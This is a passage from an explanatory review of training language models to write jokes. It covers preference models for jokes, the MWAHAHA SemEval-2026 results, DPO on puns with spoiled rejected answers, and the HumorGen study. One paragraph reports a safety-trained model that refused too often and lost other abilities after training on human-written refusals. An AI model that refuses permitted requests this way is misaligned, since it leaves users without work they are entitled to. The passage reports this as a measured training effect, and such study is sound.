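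But the discarded answers can show whether people found either joke funny, which an ordinary comparison can't record. Suppose 100 people compare jokes A and B. Thirty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 call it a draw. If those 50 liked both jokes, a developer might want a model to learn from both. If they disliked both, A is a poor example to learn from. Without the draws, A wins 60% of the time in either case.

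A draw can't become a preference pair for DPO, because it has no winner. Developers could still use "both bad" votes to decide which winning jokes to leave out of the training data. This could matter a lot if the quality of the chosen answers counts most, as Pan and colleagues found. This information may be hard to get from a model judge. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, even though ties included cases where both answers were poor.

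### Seventeen ways to describe a joke

To predict people's choices, Tikhonov and Ivanov needed to describe jokes in numbers. They showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked it to write seven to ten short notes on how the two jokes differed, which produced several thousand notes. They grouped notes with similar meanings, dropped the small groups and had a language model merge the duplicates. That left 17 features, including a clear punchline, wordplay, a fresh perspective, exaggeration and dark humour.

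A language model then rates jokes on these features. In the pointwise version, it scores one joke at a time from 0 to 1 on each feature. In the pairwise version, it compares two jokes and rates which fits each feature better, on a scale from 1 for the first joke to 0 for the second. A regression (a simple statistical model) then estimates from people's choices how much weight to give each feature, drops features that add little, and predicts the winner from the rest.

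One example compares two jokes about pi. In the first, someone claims to know all the digits but always forgets the order. In the second, someone keeps telling a friend who is afraid of pi that it's irrational. The first joke gets 1.0 for natural dialogue and 0.95 for a fresh perspective. The second wins outright on wordplay, and they tie on the clarity of the punchline.

Some of the marks are less convincing. The second joke gets nearly all the credit for economy of words, although both jokes are 17 words long and the second continues after its punchline with "but he doesn't listen". This may be another case of a model exaggerating a small difference because it has to compare the two jokes.

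### What the accuracy figures compare

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested both versions on three datasets. The first consists of jokes from Reddit, paired according to readers' votes. In the second, raters recruited through Scale AI judged jokes written by people and by models. The third is Humor Arena. In each test, they trained on nine tenths of the pairs and predicted the rest, rotating until they had predicted every pair. They also tested a model judge without features, asking it only which joke was better.

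| Data | Pairwise features | Pointwise features | Plain model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 63% | 41% |
| Scale AI | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |

Tikhonov and Ivanov take these results as evidence that comparisons give a stronger signal than absolute scores. However, both versions learned from the same labels, which recorded the winner of each pair, and differed only in whether a language model described the two jokes together or one at a time. The experiment therefore shows that the language model described differences better when it was given both jokes, but not whether a developer should ask people for scores or for comparisons.

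The pointwise version scores each joke separately and then compares the totals, and it may do badly because this loses small differences. In Tikhonov and Ivanov's sample, a pun about tyres and inflation, 12 of the 17 scores are exactly 0 or 1. If another joke also gets a 1 for its punchline, the two jokes count as equal on that feature, however much their punchlines differ. In the pairwise example about pi, only 3 of the 17 marks are at either end of the scale.

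The pairwise version's 77% on Humor Arena is high for predicting one person's choice. In the trial by Ajayi and Mitra, the alpha of 0.416 means that two people picked the same joke roughly 71% of the time. With that much disagreement, even a predictor that always chose the majority's pick would match a single person's choice at most 82% of the time. Humor Arena's pairs were probably easier to predict, because Ajayi and Mitra's pairs were closely matched and Tikhonov and Ivanov had dropped the pairs that visitors called a draw.

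The plain judge's results are odd because random guessing between two jokes would be right half the time. If the judge always picked a joke, a developer could reverse its choices and be right 68% of the time on the Scale AI data, which is better than the trained model. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain why the judge did so badly.

Perhaps the judge often called a tie, and each tie counted as an error. A judge that tied on 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 32%. Ajayi and Mitra's finding that simple prompts for comparing jokes led to too many ties fits this explanation, but GPT-4.1 rarely called ties between chatbot answers. The judge may also tend to pick jokes that people find worse, though that would be surprising, since prompted models in the caption studies usually did better than chance. Without an explanation for its score, the plain judge is a poor baseline, and the large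 gap between it and the trained models is weak evidence of how much the features help.

### Reddit votes and other people's taste

Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained on each dataset and tested on the others. The table gives accuracy with pairwise features, then with pointwise features in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% (63%) | 52% (51%) | 51% (54%) |
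| Scale AI | 72% (46%) | 64% (58%) | 66% (57%) |
| Humor Arena | 61% (44%) | 61% (52%) | 77% (45%) |

Pairwise features transferred better in five of the six cases where the training and test data differed. They averaged about 60% in those cases, while pointwise features averaged 51%, barely better than guessing.

The model trained on Reddit had the highest accuracy on its own data, predicting which joke had more votes 83% of the time, but its accuracy was close to chance when it predicted what the other two groups would choose. A joke-writing model trained on the same Reddit pairs might produce jokes that appeal only to Reddit users.

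Reddit votes are a free, ready-made source of preference pairs, but a joke's vote count also depends on how many people saw it. A joke posted at a busy hour gets more readers, and early votes can move it up the page, where more people see it and vote. Two equally funny jokes can therefore get very different totals. Tikhonov and Ivanov mention both visibility and timing as reasons to treat the votes as noisy.

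People also often repost jokes. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, a model can look accurate because it has already seen the joke. Tikhonov and Ivanov tried to keep near-duplicates from appearing in both sets. When two copies of the same joke get very different vote counts, the gap can't be due to how funny the joke is. A developer could therefore use reposts to estimate how large a gap has to be before it suggests that one joke is funnier than another.

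Reddit votes contain some information about what other people find funny, since the model trained on Scale AI's raters predicted them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% on its own data. Part of the reason may be that the two datasets share material. According to Ivanov and Tikhonov, the experiment with human raters compared generated jokes with a high-quality selection of Reddit jokes. The transfer probably works only one way because Reddit votes reflect both general taste and features that matter only on Reddit, and a model trained on the votes relies mostly on the Reddit-specific features.

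Reddit jokes are also hard to use for DPO because people didn't write them in answer to a prompt. A developer could put the same request, such as "tell me a joke", in front of every joke. Any two jokes would then form a valid pair, but the model wouldn't be trained to joke about a requested subject.

### Picking a joke instead of training the writer

lmfaoooo applies the preference model to jokes that existing models write. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 first list associations with the prompt, expand and refine the list, and then combine the associations into jokes. The prompts also push the models towards less likely outputs, to avoid stock jokes. This produces 50 candidates per prompt. A program removes those that break the competition's rules and keeps one joke from each group of near-duplicates. The preference model then compares the remaining jokes in pairs, and the Bradley–Terry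 model or a similar method turns the results into a ranking.

How much this helps depends on the number of candidates and the accuracy of the preference model. The table shows the chosen joke's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate, assuming that quality is normally distributed and the preference model's errors are random. Accuracy is the chance that the model puts two random candidates in the right order.

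| Accuracy | 5 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 61% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 77% | 0.87 | 1.69 |
| 100% | 1.16 | 2.25 |

If a preference model with 77% accuracy chose from 50 jokes, its pick would be about as good as a joke that beats 95% of the pool, compared with about 78% for a model with 61% accuracy. Better accuracy can help more than extra candidates, since choosing from five jokes with the 77% model gives a better result than choosing from 50 with the 61% model.

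The 61% row may better reflect lmfaoooo's situation in the competition. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adapt the preference model to MWAHAHA's voters, using votes from a trial round, but the competition's schedule didn't allow it. They instead relied on a model trained on the choices of Humor Arena's visitors. That model was right 61% of the time on both of the other data sets. Fifty answers to the same headline are also likely to be more alike than two random jokes, which makes them harder to rank.

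Picking from candidates has some advantages over DPO. The writer's weights stay the same, so training can't make good jokes less likely or turn a small habit into a constant one. A developer can also use a different preference model for each audience without retraining the writer. But every joke shown to a user requires 50 drafts and up to 1,225 comparisons, whereas DPO takes a lot of computation once, during training, and no extra computation for each joke afterwards. Picking also can't produce a kind of joke that the writer never writes.

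### The MWAHAHA competition

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes MWAHAHA, short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate", as the first shared task on general-purpose humour generation. It had 309 registered users, and 37 teams submitted systems to the final round. The main task was to write short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, and a second task was to write captions for GIFs.

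To stop systems from repeating memorised jokes, the organisers required each joke either to include two words that rarely occur together or to relate to a given news headline (MWAHAHA, 2025). For "hammer" and "laptop", a system called RAGthoven wrote about someone who taps a frozen laptop with a hammer: "Now it runs perfectly and flinches every time I walk into the room" (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, 2026).

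The rare words had little effect on the final results. Of the 300 test prompts in each language, 275 had only a headline, 24 had a headline and two words, and one had only the words. The organisers provided prompts but no rated jokes, so teams had to find their own data on what people like. Later research, including *HumorGen*, has also used the prompts.

People then compared two systems' jokes for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. Anyone on the internet except the entrants could vote. The organisers also recruited paid raters through Prolific, as Chiruzzo (2026) had told entrants they might in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*. According to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, the organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws a new random sample from the votes and recalculates the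 ratings, then gives the range that covers 95% of the results.

The organisers also entered a baseline, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts. It tied for first place in every subtask.

| Main task | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash baseline | 1081 (1st) | 1140 (1st) | 1053 (1st) |
| Highest-rated competitor | 1080 (1st) | 1182 (1st) | 1120 (1st) |
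| RAGthoven | 1045 (1st) | 1182 (1st) | 1045 (1st) |
| lmfaoooo | 1041 (1st) | 1091 (2nd) | 1081 (1st) |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 | 2 | 8 |

For lmfaoooo, the 95% intervals were 1009 to 1064 in English, 1053 to 1121 in Spanish and 1031 to 1127 in Chinese. The differences at the top are small. With a 40-point lead over lmfaoooo in English, the baseline should win about 56% of their comparisons. If voters had compared only those two systems, it would have taken nearly 300 votes to distinguish that rate from an even split.

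### Why a tie doesn't mean two systems are equal

The organisers rank each system by the number of others that are significantly better, meaning those whose whole interval lies above its own. A system with none above it ranks first. This rule can produce strange results, as it did with three systems in the organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025).

| System | Rating | 95% interval | Rank |
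|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1096 | 1054 to 1154 | 2 |
| jjuliar | 1021 | 991 to 1050 | 4 |
| bebra | 1020 | 973 to 1063 | 2 |

The baseline's interval overlaps with bebra's, and bebra's overlaps with jjuliar's. But the baseline's interval starts at 1054 and jjuliar's ends at 1050, so the baseline is significantly better than jjuliar even though both tie with bebra. Ties are therefore not transitive. They can also give jjuliar a worse rank than bebra despite its slightly higher rating, because jjuliar's interval is narrow enough to fall entirely below the baseline's, while bebra's is wide enough to overlap it.

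A tie means only that the votes did not separate two systems under this rule. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a significant difference. If the baseline's interval in the English final was about as wide as lmfaoooo's, the 40-point gap between the two systems is roughly two standard errors, about the usual threshold for significance. The baseline may therefore have been slightly better than lmfaoooo, although both came first.

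### What the baseline's result means for complicated systems

Most of the elaborate systems improved on the baseline only marginally or not at all. RAGthoven uses one prompt to plan a joke, another to write 12 versions, a third to criticise them and a fourth to choose one. It also retrieves examples from a collection of 98 jokes. Šuppa and colleagues tried giving the models more freedom to plan and revise, with up to 36 rounds of work per joke, but on 12 test prompts they didn't think the jokes were better. They conclude that making a system more elaborate has diminishing returns when the underlying model is strong.

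Other teams also generated many jokes and chose among them. Bubus, Soyal and colleagues (2026), in *XplaiNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used a model judge with personas and tied for first in English, with a rating of 1079. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, generated up to 50 jokes per prompt and combined an automatic ranking with human judgement. Even with people helping to choose, their system came second in Chinese, where the baseline tied for first.

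In *INF-rsrs at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Bazzo, Faé and colleagues (2026) argue that simple prompting hits a hard ceiling in creative work. To support the claim, they built a system that generates jokes and selects among them. It tied for first in English with a rating of 1060, but it did not get past any such ceiling, since the simply prompted baseline was rated 1081.

The competition can't show that selection is useless, because the systems used different underlying models. RAGthoven's final version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its result reflects both the pipeline and the model, and the same is true of lmfaoooo's result. To measure what lmfaoooo's preference model adds, Tikhonov and Ivanov would have to enter a random joke from each pool of candidates alongside the chosen one and let people vote. The competition result doesn't support their claim that the hard part of humour generation is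 now choosing the best joke rather than writing good candidates, though the claim may be true.

Castro and colleagues list reinforcement learning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of a model, among the entrants' methods. But no trained system was significantly better than the baseline under the organisers' rule, since the baseline tied for first in every subtask. A developer who plans to use DPO for jokes should therefore compare the trained model with both the same model before training and a good current model given a simple prompt.

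## Puns: building the worse half of each pair

Collections of jokes are easy to find, but most contain only jokes that somebody liked. DPO also needs a worse answer to each prompt, which a language model can write by attempting its own joke or spoiling a real one. Puns suit this approach because software can check part of what makes a pun work.

A pun uses one word to suggest two meanings. The word may have both meanings, as "pitch" does in music and football, or it may sound like another word, as in this example from *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025): "I bought a boat because it was for sail." A program given the two words can check that the right one appears in the sentence, but not whether the sentence makes a reader think of both meanings or whether it is funny. The program would therefore accept the results of "lazy pun generation", which *A good pun is its own reword* (2024)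 describes as a model stating the two meanings separately instead of combining them.

Suppose the prompt asks for a pun on "pitch", and the chosen answer is "The tone-deaf striker missed the match because he couldn't find the pitch." A model could supply the rejected answer in several ways.

| Type of rejected answer | Example |
|---|---|
| An attempt without the pun word | The tone-deaf striker sang so badly that the crowd went home. |
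| An attempt with the pun word but no humour | The striker ran onto the pitch and waved to the crowd. |
| Any attempt, whatever its quality | The striker hit a high note when he ran onto the pitch. |
| The real pun with the humour edited out | The tone-deaf striker missed the match because he couldn't find the stadium. |

The line about the high note is a passable pun, so rejecting every attempt means training the model against some of its better work.

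### Structure first, then humour

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are U a Joke Master?*, filtered the model's attempts before using them as the rejected half of each pair. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2 for English and Baichuan2 for Chinese. The English training set was 1,918 puns from a 2017 research competition. They built the Chinese set from 28,269 online jokes. A classifier picked out likely puns, ChatGPT marked the pun words, and three postgraduates corrected the results. This left 2,106 puns, and they trained on 1,684 of them.

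The training has two stages, and a real pun is the chosen answer in both. In the first stage, the rejected sentences break a rule about which words may appear. An English sentence must contain the pun word and, if the pun depends on sound, must not contain the word it sounds like. A Chinese pun that depends on sound must contain both words. In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes new sentences, and those a humour classifier labels unfunny become the rejected answers.

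With ordinary DPO, the second stage partly undid the first. An unfunny sentence may still use the pun word correctly, so making that sentence less likely works against what the model has just learned. The share of sentences that passed the rule fell from 100% to 92% in English and from 91% to 80% in Chinese.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a third sentence to each pair, one that the model wrote itself and that passes the rule. The rejected sentence now has to fail both the rule and the humour check. The new loss is

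loss = −log σ(r_real − r_own) − log σ(r_own − r_bad)

where each r is beta times the change in that sentence's log-probability since the first stage. The loss is lowest when the real pun gains most, the model's own well-formed sentence comes second and the bad sentence comes last. At the start, one term pushes the well-formed sentence down exactly as hard as the other pushes it up. Training therefore begins by favouring the real pun over the bad sentence, without penalising correct structure.

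The three postgraduates tested the models by judging sentences for 50 prompts in each language. They decided whether each sentence was a pun and whether it was funnier than ChatGPT's. The English results follow.

| Model | Passed the rule | Judged a pun | Funnier than ChatGPT | Less funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 89% | 22% | 32% | 36% |
| SFT on real puns | 85% | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| DPO for both goals at once | 95% | 28% | 42% | 34% |
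| Structure stage only | 100% | 26% | 34% | 44% |
| Structure, then ordinary DPO for humour | 92% | 46% | 62% | 24% |
| Structure, then the three-sentence loss | 99% | 56% | 68% | 14% |

In Chinese, the full method raised the share of sentences judged to be puns from 14% to 44%, and the share funnier than ChatGPT's from 18% to 64%. When Chen and colleagues reversed the stages, training for humour first and structure second, only 46% of the English sentences and 32% of the Chinese ones were funnier than ChatGPT's.

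The models also seem to have learned something from the rejected sentences that they did not learn from real puns alone. After the structure stage, the English model won 34% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. More SFT on the real puns raised that to 42%, while ordinary DPO from the same starting point raised it to 62%.

The rule is useful for finding bad sentences but is a poor measure of success. After the structure stage, every English sentence passed it, yet the judges accepted only 26% as puns. Only 87% of real English puns passed. An older system, asked for a pun on "cannily" and "Cannes", produced "She cannily invested in the stock market", which passes the rule but has only one meaning.

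The human test was small, so the gap between 46% and 56%, which is only five sentences, could easily be chance. The gap between 28% and 56% is harder to attribute to chance. The judges had also labelled the Chinese puns, and that work may have shaped their idea of a good pun. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5, so beating it is little evidence of how these models would compare with current ones.

One of the trained model's best lines, "Old deans never die; they just lose their faculties," may not be original, since the collection contains the same joke about "old principles". In a test set drawn from the same English collection, Zangari and Marcuzzo found that 171 of the 173 texts with this formula or one of five other common patterns were puns. A model can learn such a formula without learning how to find a new double meaning.

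### Real puns against a model's own attempts

A 2025 study of Japanese puns tried a harder task, turning a plain sentence into a pun without changing its meaning. A classic Japanese pun is "futon ga futton da" (the futon blew away), in which two words sound nearly the same. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 67,000 puns from a database as plain sentences. After filtering, they had about 172,000 pairs of plain sentences and puns.

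They first used SFT to teach a small model, a Japanese version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to turn the plain sentences back into puns. The SFT model then attempted the training sentences again. For DPO, the chosen answer was always the real pun and the rejected one was the model's attempt. To guard against likelihood displacement, they used a variant of the loss meant to raise the probability of the chosen answer as well as lower that of the rejected one.

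| Text | Neural detector: share that are puns | Rule-based detector: share that are puns | Similarity to the plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 34.9% | 20.9% | 1 |
| After SFT | 75.3% | 50.0% | 0.813 |
| After SFT and DPO | 77.6% | 57.9% | 0.738 |
| Real puns | 90.5% | 82.6% | 0.803 |

DPO added 2.3 points on one detector and 7.9 on the other. Both detectors check for similar sounds within a sentence, so these gains show that the output was more pun-like but don't show that it was funnier. The detectors also make many mistakes. The neural one labels more than a third of the plain sentences as puns.

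No people rated the jokes, so the only evidence about funniness comes from using GPT-4o as a judge. It judged the DPO model's pun funnier than the SFT model's in 66% of comparisons and less funny in 12%. It preferred the real pun to the DPO model's in 46% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 34%.

As a side effect, DPO made the model's puns less faithful to the plain sentence, as the last column of the table shows. Real puns were slightly less similar to that sentence than the SFT model's attempts, at 0.803 against 0.813. After DPO, similarity fell to 0.738, well below both. The researchers attribute the drop to this difference in the data. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect when one extra bold heading per answer turned into dozens, but here the model drifted away from what the user had asked it to say.

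### Editing the humour out

In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models to remove the humour from human-written jokes. Most of the jokes were headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. In an earlier online game, players had to turn these headlines into believable news with as few changes as possible, for example by deleting "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species". Horvitz and colleagues gave models the same task, and the reverse task of making serious headlines funny. American students then rated 100 headlines of each kind.

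| Headlines | Taken for real news | At least slightly funny |
|---|---|---|
| Original *Onion* headlines | 4% | 68% |
| *Onion* headlines edited by players | 33% | 21% |
| *Onion* headlines edited by GPT-4 | 49% | 21% |
| Serious headlines that GPT-4 tried to make funny | 10% | 45% |

GPT-4 removed humour as well as the players did, but it was much worse than *The Onion*'s writers at creating it. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to write probable text, while a joke often depends on an improbable word. A model can spoil the joke by replacing that word with one of many likely ones, but to write a joke it has to find one of the few surprising words that also make sense. Even a crude program that swapped three unexpected words for more predictable ones left only 15% of the headlines at least slightly funny, though some no longer made sense.

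A small edit isolates the joke, because the two versions have the same subject, nearly the same length and most of the same words. In DPO, the shared words at the start cancel exactly, because they add the same amount to both log-probabilities. If we ignore the full stop, the margin for the "pitch" and "stadium" sentences is

β × [log(π(pitch) / π_ref(pitch)) − log(π(stadium) / π_ref(stadium))]

where each probability is for the next word after "…because he couldn't find the". Training on this pair therefore teaches the model how to finish the joke. It gives the model no direct credit for thinking of a tone-deaf striker, although a pun needs that set-up too. The model's own failed attempts lack this precision, but they do let DPO compare whole jokes.

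Training on pairs this similar also risks the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) reports that a model's summaries got markedly worse after training on pairs that were too alike. Horvitz and colleagues trained only joke detectors on their edited headlines, so their results don't show whether training on such pairs would make a model funnier.

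Some edits also leave the joke in place. In one *Onion* headline, the rock singer Tom Petty plans to play "some new stuff he's been working on" at the Super Bowl, where the audience would want the hits. A player moved the concert to Coachella, a music festival where new songs are normal. GPT-4 kept the Super Bowl and changed the phrase to "new material", which removed only the casual wording. DPO on the original headline and GPT-4's edit would mostly teach a model to write casually.

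A second check by a model can remove failed edits. When GPT-4 edited humorous tweets in a mixture of English and Hindi, people still found 16% of the edited versions humorous, compared with 48% of the originals. After GPT-4 discarded the edits it still considered humorous, the figure fell to 3.6%, but fewer than half of the edits were left.

This check may discard even more usable material with puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo spoiled 200 puns by replacing the pun word with a synonym, similar-sounding nonsense or a random word. GPT-4o did best of the seven models they tested, but it recognised only 33% to 59% of the spoiled puns as non-puns, depending on the replacement. It would mistake many usable rejected answers for puns and throw them out.

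### Learning who wrote the joke

In both pun studies, people wrote every chosen answer and a model wrote every rejected one. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by learning any habit that separates the two authors, whether or not it has to do with humour. (*HumorGen* avoids this particular problem because models wrote both jokes in each pair.)

Length is the simplest such habit. The real English puns averaged 12 words, while LLaMA2-7B's sentences averaged 60. If the rejected sentences in the first stage were like the model's usual output, length alone would have been enough to identify most of them. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because Baichuan2's Chinese puns were already about as long as the real ones, and the training improved those too.

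The humour classifier that Chen and colleagues used for English may have had a similar weakness. They trained it on a data set of 100,000 Reddit jokes and 100,000 news headlines from *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020). Annamoradnejad and Zoghi had matched the jokes and headlines for length and capital letters, and their detector was right 98.2% of the time. But a detector can do well on this data by recognising headlines instead of jokes.

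Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023), in *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, tested that detector on *Onion* headlines and their serious versions, where it got an F1 of 0.05. On the English pun collection that Chen and colleagues used, it got 0.84, about the same as calling every text a pun would get. The second test is a little unfair because some of the non-puns were other kinds of jokes. Chen and colleagues trained a different model on the data, but some of the sentences it marked as unfunny may simply have sounded like news.

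Horvitz and colleagues guarded against this better. They tested their joke detectors on headline pairs in which people had written both versions, so recognising a machine's style could not help. A detector trained on headlines that players had edited to spoil the joke was right 80.3% of the time. Accuracy was about 4 points lower, at 76.5%, when GPT-4 made the edits, and 14 points lower, at 66.3%, when the detector was trained on unrelated news instead.

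In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut in DPO itself, using long humanities and social science texts from the web. They had a model clean up each text and write an instruction that the text could answer, and then had the model answer the instruction itself. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on different kinds of pairs and averaged its scores on tests of emotional understanding, role-play, writing and social skills.

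| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 62.0 |
| Web text | Model's answer | 60.5 |
| Whichever of the two a judge scored higher | The other one | 63.5 |
| Web text | The same text, made worse by a model | 62.1 |
| Model's answer | The same answer, made worse by a model | 63.1 |
| Whichever of the two a judge scored higher | The same text, made worse by a model | 65.4 |

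Always preferring the web text made Qwen3-8B worse than it was without training. The loss also fell unusually fast, which suggests that the model had found an easy way to tell the answers apart. But many of the labels may have been wrong, because the judge scored the model's answer higher in 78% of pairs. The same model wrote and judged those answers, so it may have favoured them. Wrong labels are probably less common with puns, since real puns from a collection should usually beat a small model's attempts.

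Pairing web text with a worse version of itself, the closest match in these results to pairing a joke with a spoiled version, produced almost no gain. If jokes behave the same way, editing the humour out would avoid the harm of the author shortcut but would not improve the writer much.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives another example of harm from human-written chosen answers. The developers trained their model to refuse unsafe requests. With chosen refusals written by people, it refused too often and lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model generated the chosen refusals itself. The developers attribute the difference to the low probability the model assigned to the human wording.

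Several controls could show whether a model trained on puns had learned to recognise authors:

- Before training, see how well a simple classifier can tell chosen from rejected answers by length, punctuation and stock phrases. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) reduced such differences in a set of dad jokes by asking GPT for minimal edits and matching jokes and non-jokes by length.
- After training, compare dull sentences by people with good puns by a model, and see which ones DPO has made more likely.
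- Train a second model on pairs of ordinary sentences, with people's sentences chosen and a model's rejected. If its puns improve just as much, the humour in the original pairs contributed little.

Related tests suggest the problem is common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one surface feature of an answer at a time and found that such features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but at −0.12 with people's choices. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) matched pairs of creative texts for length and correctness, and found that reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time.

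Neither pun study reports any of these controls. The Japanese researchers kept near-identical puns out of both the training and test data at once, which limits memorisation but does not address authorship. Their rejected answers came from a model already trained to imitate real puns, so their style should have been closer to that of the real ones. Chen and colleagues use a three-sentence loss with two terms. One term compares sentences written by the same model, so authorship can't distinguish them. But they added that term to prevent forgetting, and the other still compares a person's pun with a model's sentence.

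Their human ratings are the best evidence that the training taught more than a style, since the judges accepted 28 of 50 English sentences as puns after the full training and 13 after the structure stage alone. A developer could test this more directly by having people sort a model's own attempts into better and worse puns, so that both halves of each pair have the same author. The chosen puns would be weaker, though, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Mixing these pairs with real puns would keep some good examples and make authorship a less reliable clue to which half is better.

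## HumorGen: pairs written and judged by models

When models write both jokes in a pair, a model trained with DPO can't reduce its loss just by learning to distinguish human writing from model writing. For *HumorGen*'s main training data, Ajayi and Mitra had models write every joke and another model pick the winners. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this data, and it ranked above much larger open models. But nearly all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DPO added nothing measurable in the main comparison.

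### From 1,200 prompts to 6,000 pairs

The prompts were 1,200 headlines and word pairs from the MWAHAHA competition. Two "teacher" models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote 24 jokes between them for each prompt. To vary the jokes, Ajayi and Mitra asked for four from each of six personas based on theories of humour. The neurotic worries about a tiny detail, the cynic mocks institutions, the absurdist follows dream logic and the wordsmith makes puns. The other two are an observer of everyday life and a relentless optimist.

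Llama 3.3 70B then compared the jokes for each prompt in pairs, and its choices gave each joke an Elo-style rating. Ajayi and Mitra first trained the student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with SFT on the ten top-rated jokes for each prompt, 12,000 in all. For DPO, they made five pairs per prompt by randomly matching jokes from the top five with jokes from the bottom five, for a total of 6,000 pairs. DPO started from the SFT model with beta at 0.1, according to the finished model's download page, *HumorGen_DPO_7B* (SaLT Lab, Carnegie Mellon University).

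The ratings may be less reliable than this sounds. Ajayi and Mitra describe a complete tournament, in which each joke would meet the other 23. But in the one ranking they print, the top three jokes all have about 1,053 points, the fourth has 1,019, the 21st has 981 and the last three have about 947. Three rounds would produce this pattern if each joke always met one with the same record, since three jokes would win every time, nine would win twice, nine would win once and three would never win. The reduced schedule they use in HumorRank also has three rounds. Three jokes would finish such a tournament unbeaten even if the judge chose at random, so some of the 6,000 pairs are probably in the wrong order.

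The labels are far from random, though. The neurotic persona supplied 27.5% of the chosen jokes and 5.5% of the rejected ones, while the wordsmith supplied 5.0% of the chosen and 31.1% of the rejected.

### What SFT and DPO each added

Ajayi and Mitra tested the results on 400 new prompts of eight kinds, from headlines to complaints such as "My printer hates me". Fifteen models each wrote a joke for every prompt. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs, and Qwen 2.5 72B judged them again as a check.

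| Model | Rating by Llama | Rating by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1336 | 1268 |
| Kimi K2 (a teacher) | 1260 | 1228 |
| Student after SFT | 1128 | 1132 |
| Student after SFT and DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| Student after SFT and offline GRPO | 1071 | 1080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1059 | 1035 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1048 | 1056 |
| Qwen3-32B | 990 | 1001 |
| Student after SFT and a comedian's jokes | 666 | 683 |
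| Student before training | 643 | 703 |

With Llama as the judge, SFT raised the student's rating by 485 points, enough to win about 94% of comparisons with the model before SFT. The student then rated above open models with up to 17 times as many parameters, but still well below Kimi K2, one of the models it had learned from.

DPO then lowered the rating by 4 points under one judge and raised it by 6 under the other, which correspond to winning 49.4% and 50.8% of comparisons with the SFT model. Each rating is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A win rate of even 55% would have produced a 35-point gap, large enough to see in both judges' ratings.

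Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT data are good enough, but their own results include an exception. They used notes written by the teachers to train a second set of students to write brainstorming notes before each joke, and removed the notes before judging. These students tended to explain their jokes. After SFT alone they did worse than the students trained without notes, but DPO usually helped them.

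| Prompts and judge | Plain student, SFT | Plain student, DPO | Note-writing student, SFT | Note-writing student, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mixed prompts, Llama | 1128 | 1124 | 1085 | 1117 |
| 400 mixed prompts, Qwen | 1132 | 1138 | 1106 | 1148 |
| 50 headlines, Llama | 1140 | 1135 | 1050 | 1031 |
| 50 headlines, Qwen | 1194 | 1203 | 1064 | 1132 |

In three of the four tests, the note-writing student gained 31 to 68 points from DPO, and the 95% intervals before and after don't overlap. In the fourth, its score dropped slightly, which could be chance. So DPO on the same 6,000 pairs of jokes, with notes added, improved a student that SFT had left with a fault to correct. The pairs didn't improve a student that was already close to the best these data could make it.

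### Why the offline version of GRPO did worse

In ordinary GRPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge scores each batch. Comparing new jokes at every step would have been slow and expensive, so Ajayi and Mitra reused the 24 jokes they already had for each prompt. They converted each joke's rating into an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations the rating is above or below the average for that prompt. The joke's weight in training is proportional to e^advantage. A joke one standard deviation above average counts 2.7 times as much as an average joke, and a joke one standard deviation below counts 0.37 times as much.

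They blame the poor result on a lopsided distribution of advantages, with a median of −0.479. They argue that a few excellent jokes raised the average, so training mostly penalised weak jokes instead of reinforcing good ones.

Two details in the paper contradict this. First, only 50.5% of the advantages were negative. The median is −0.479 because hardly any advantages fell between that value and zero, as one would expect if most jokes had won one or two of three comparisons. Second, e^advantage is always positive, so the formula never penalises a joke. The student learns to imitate all 24, the good ones more strongly than the bad.

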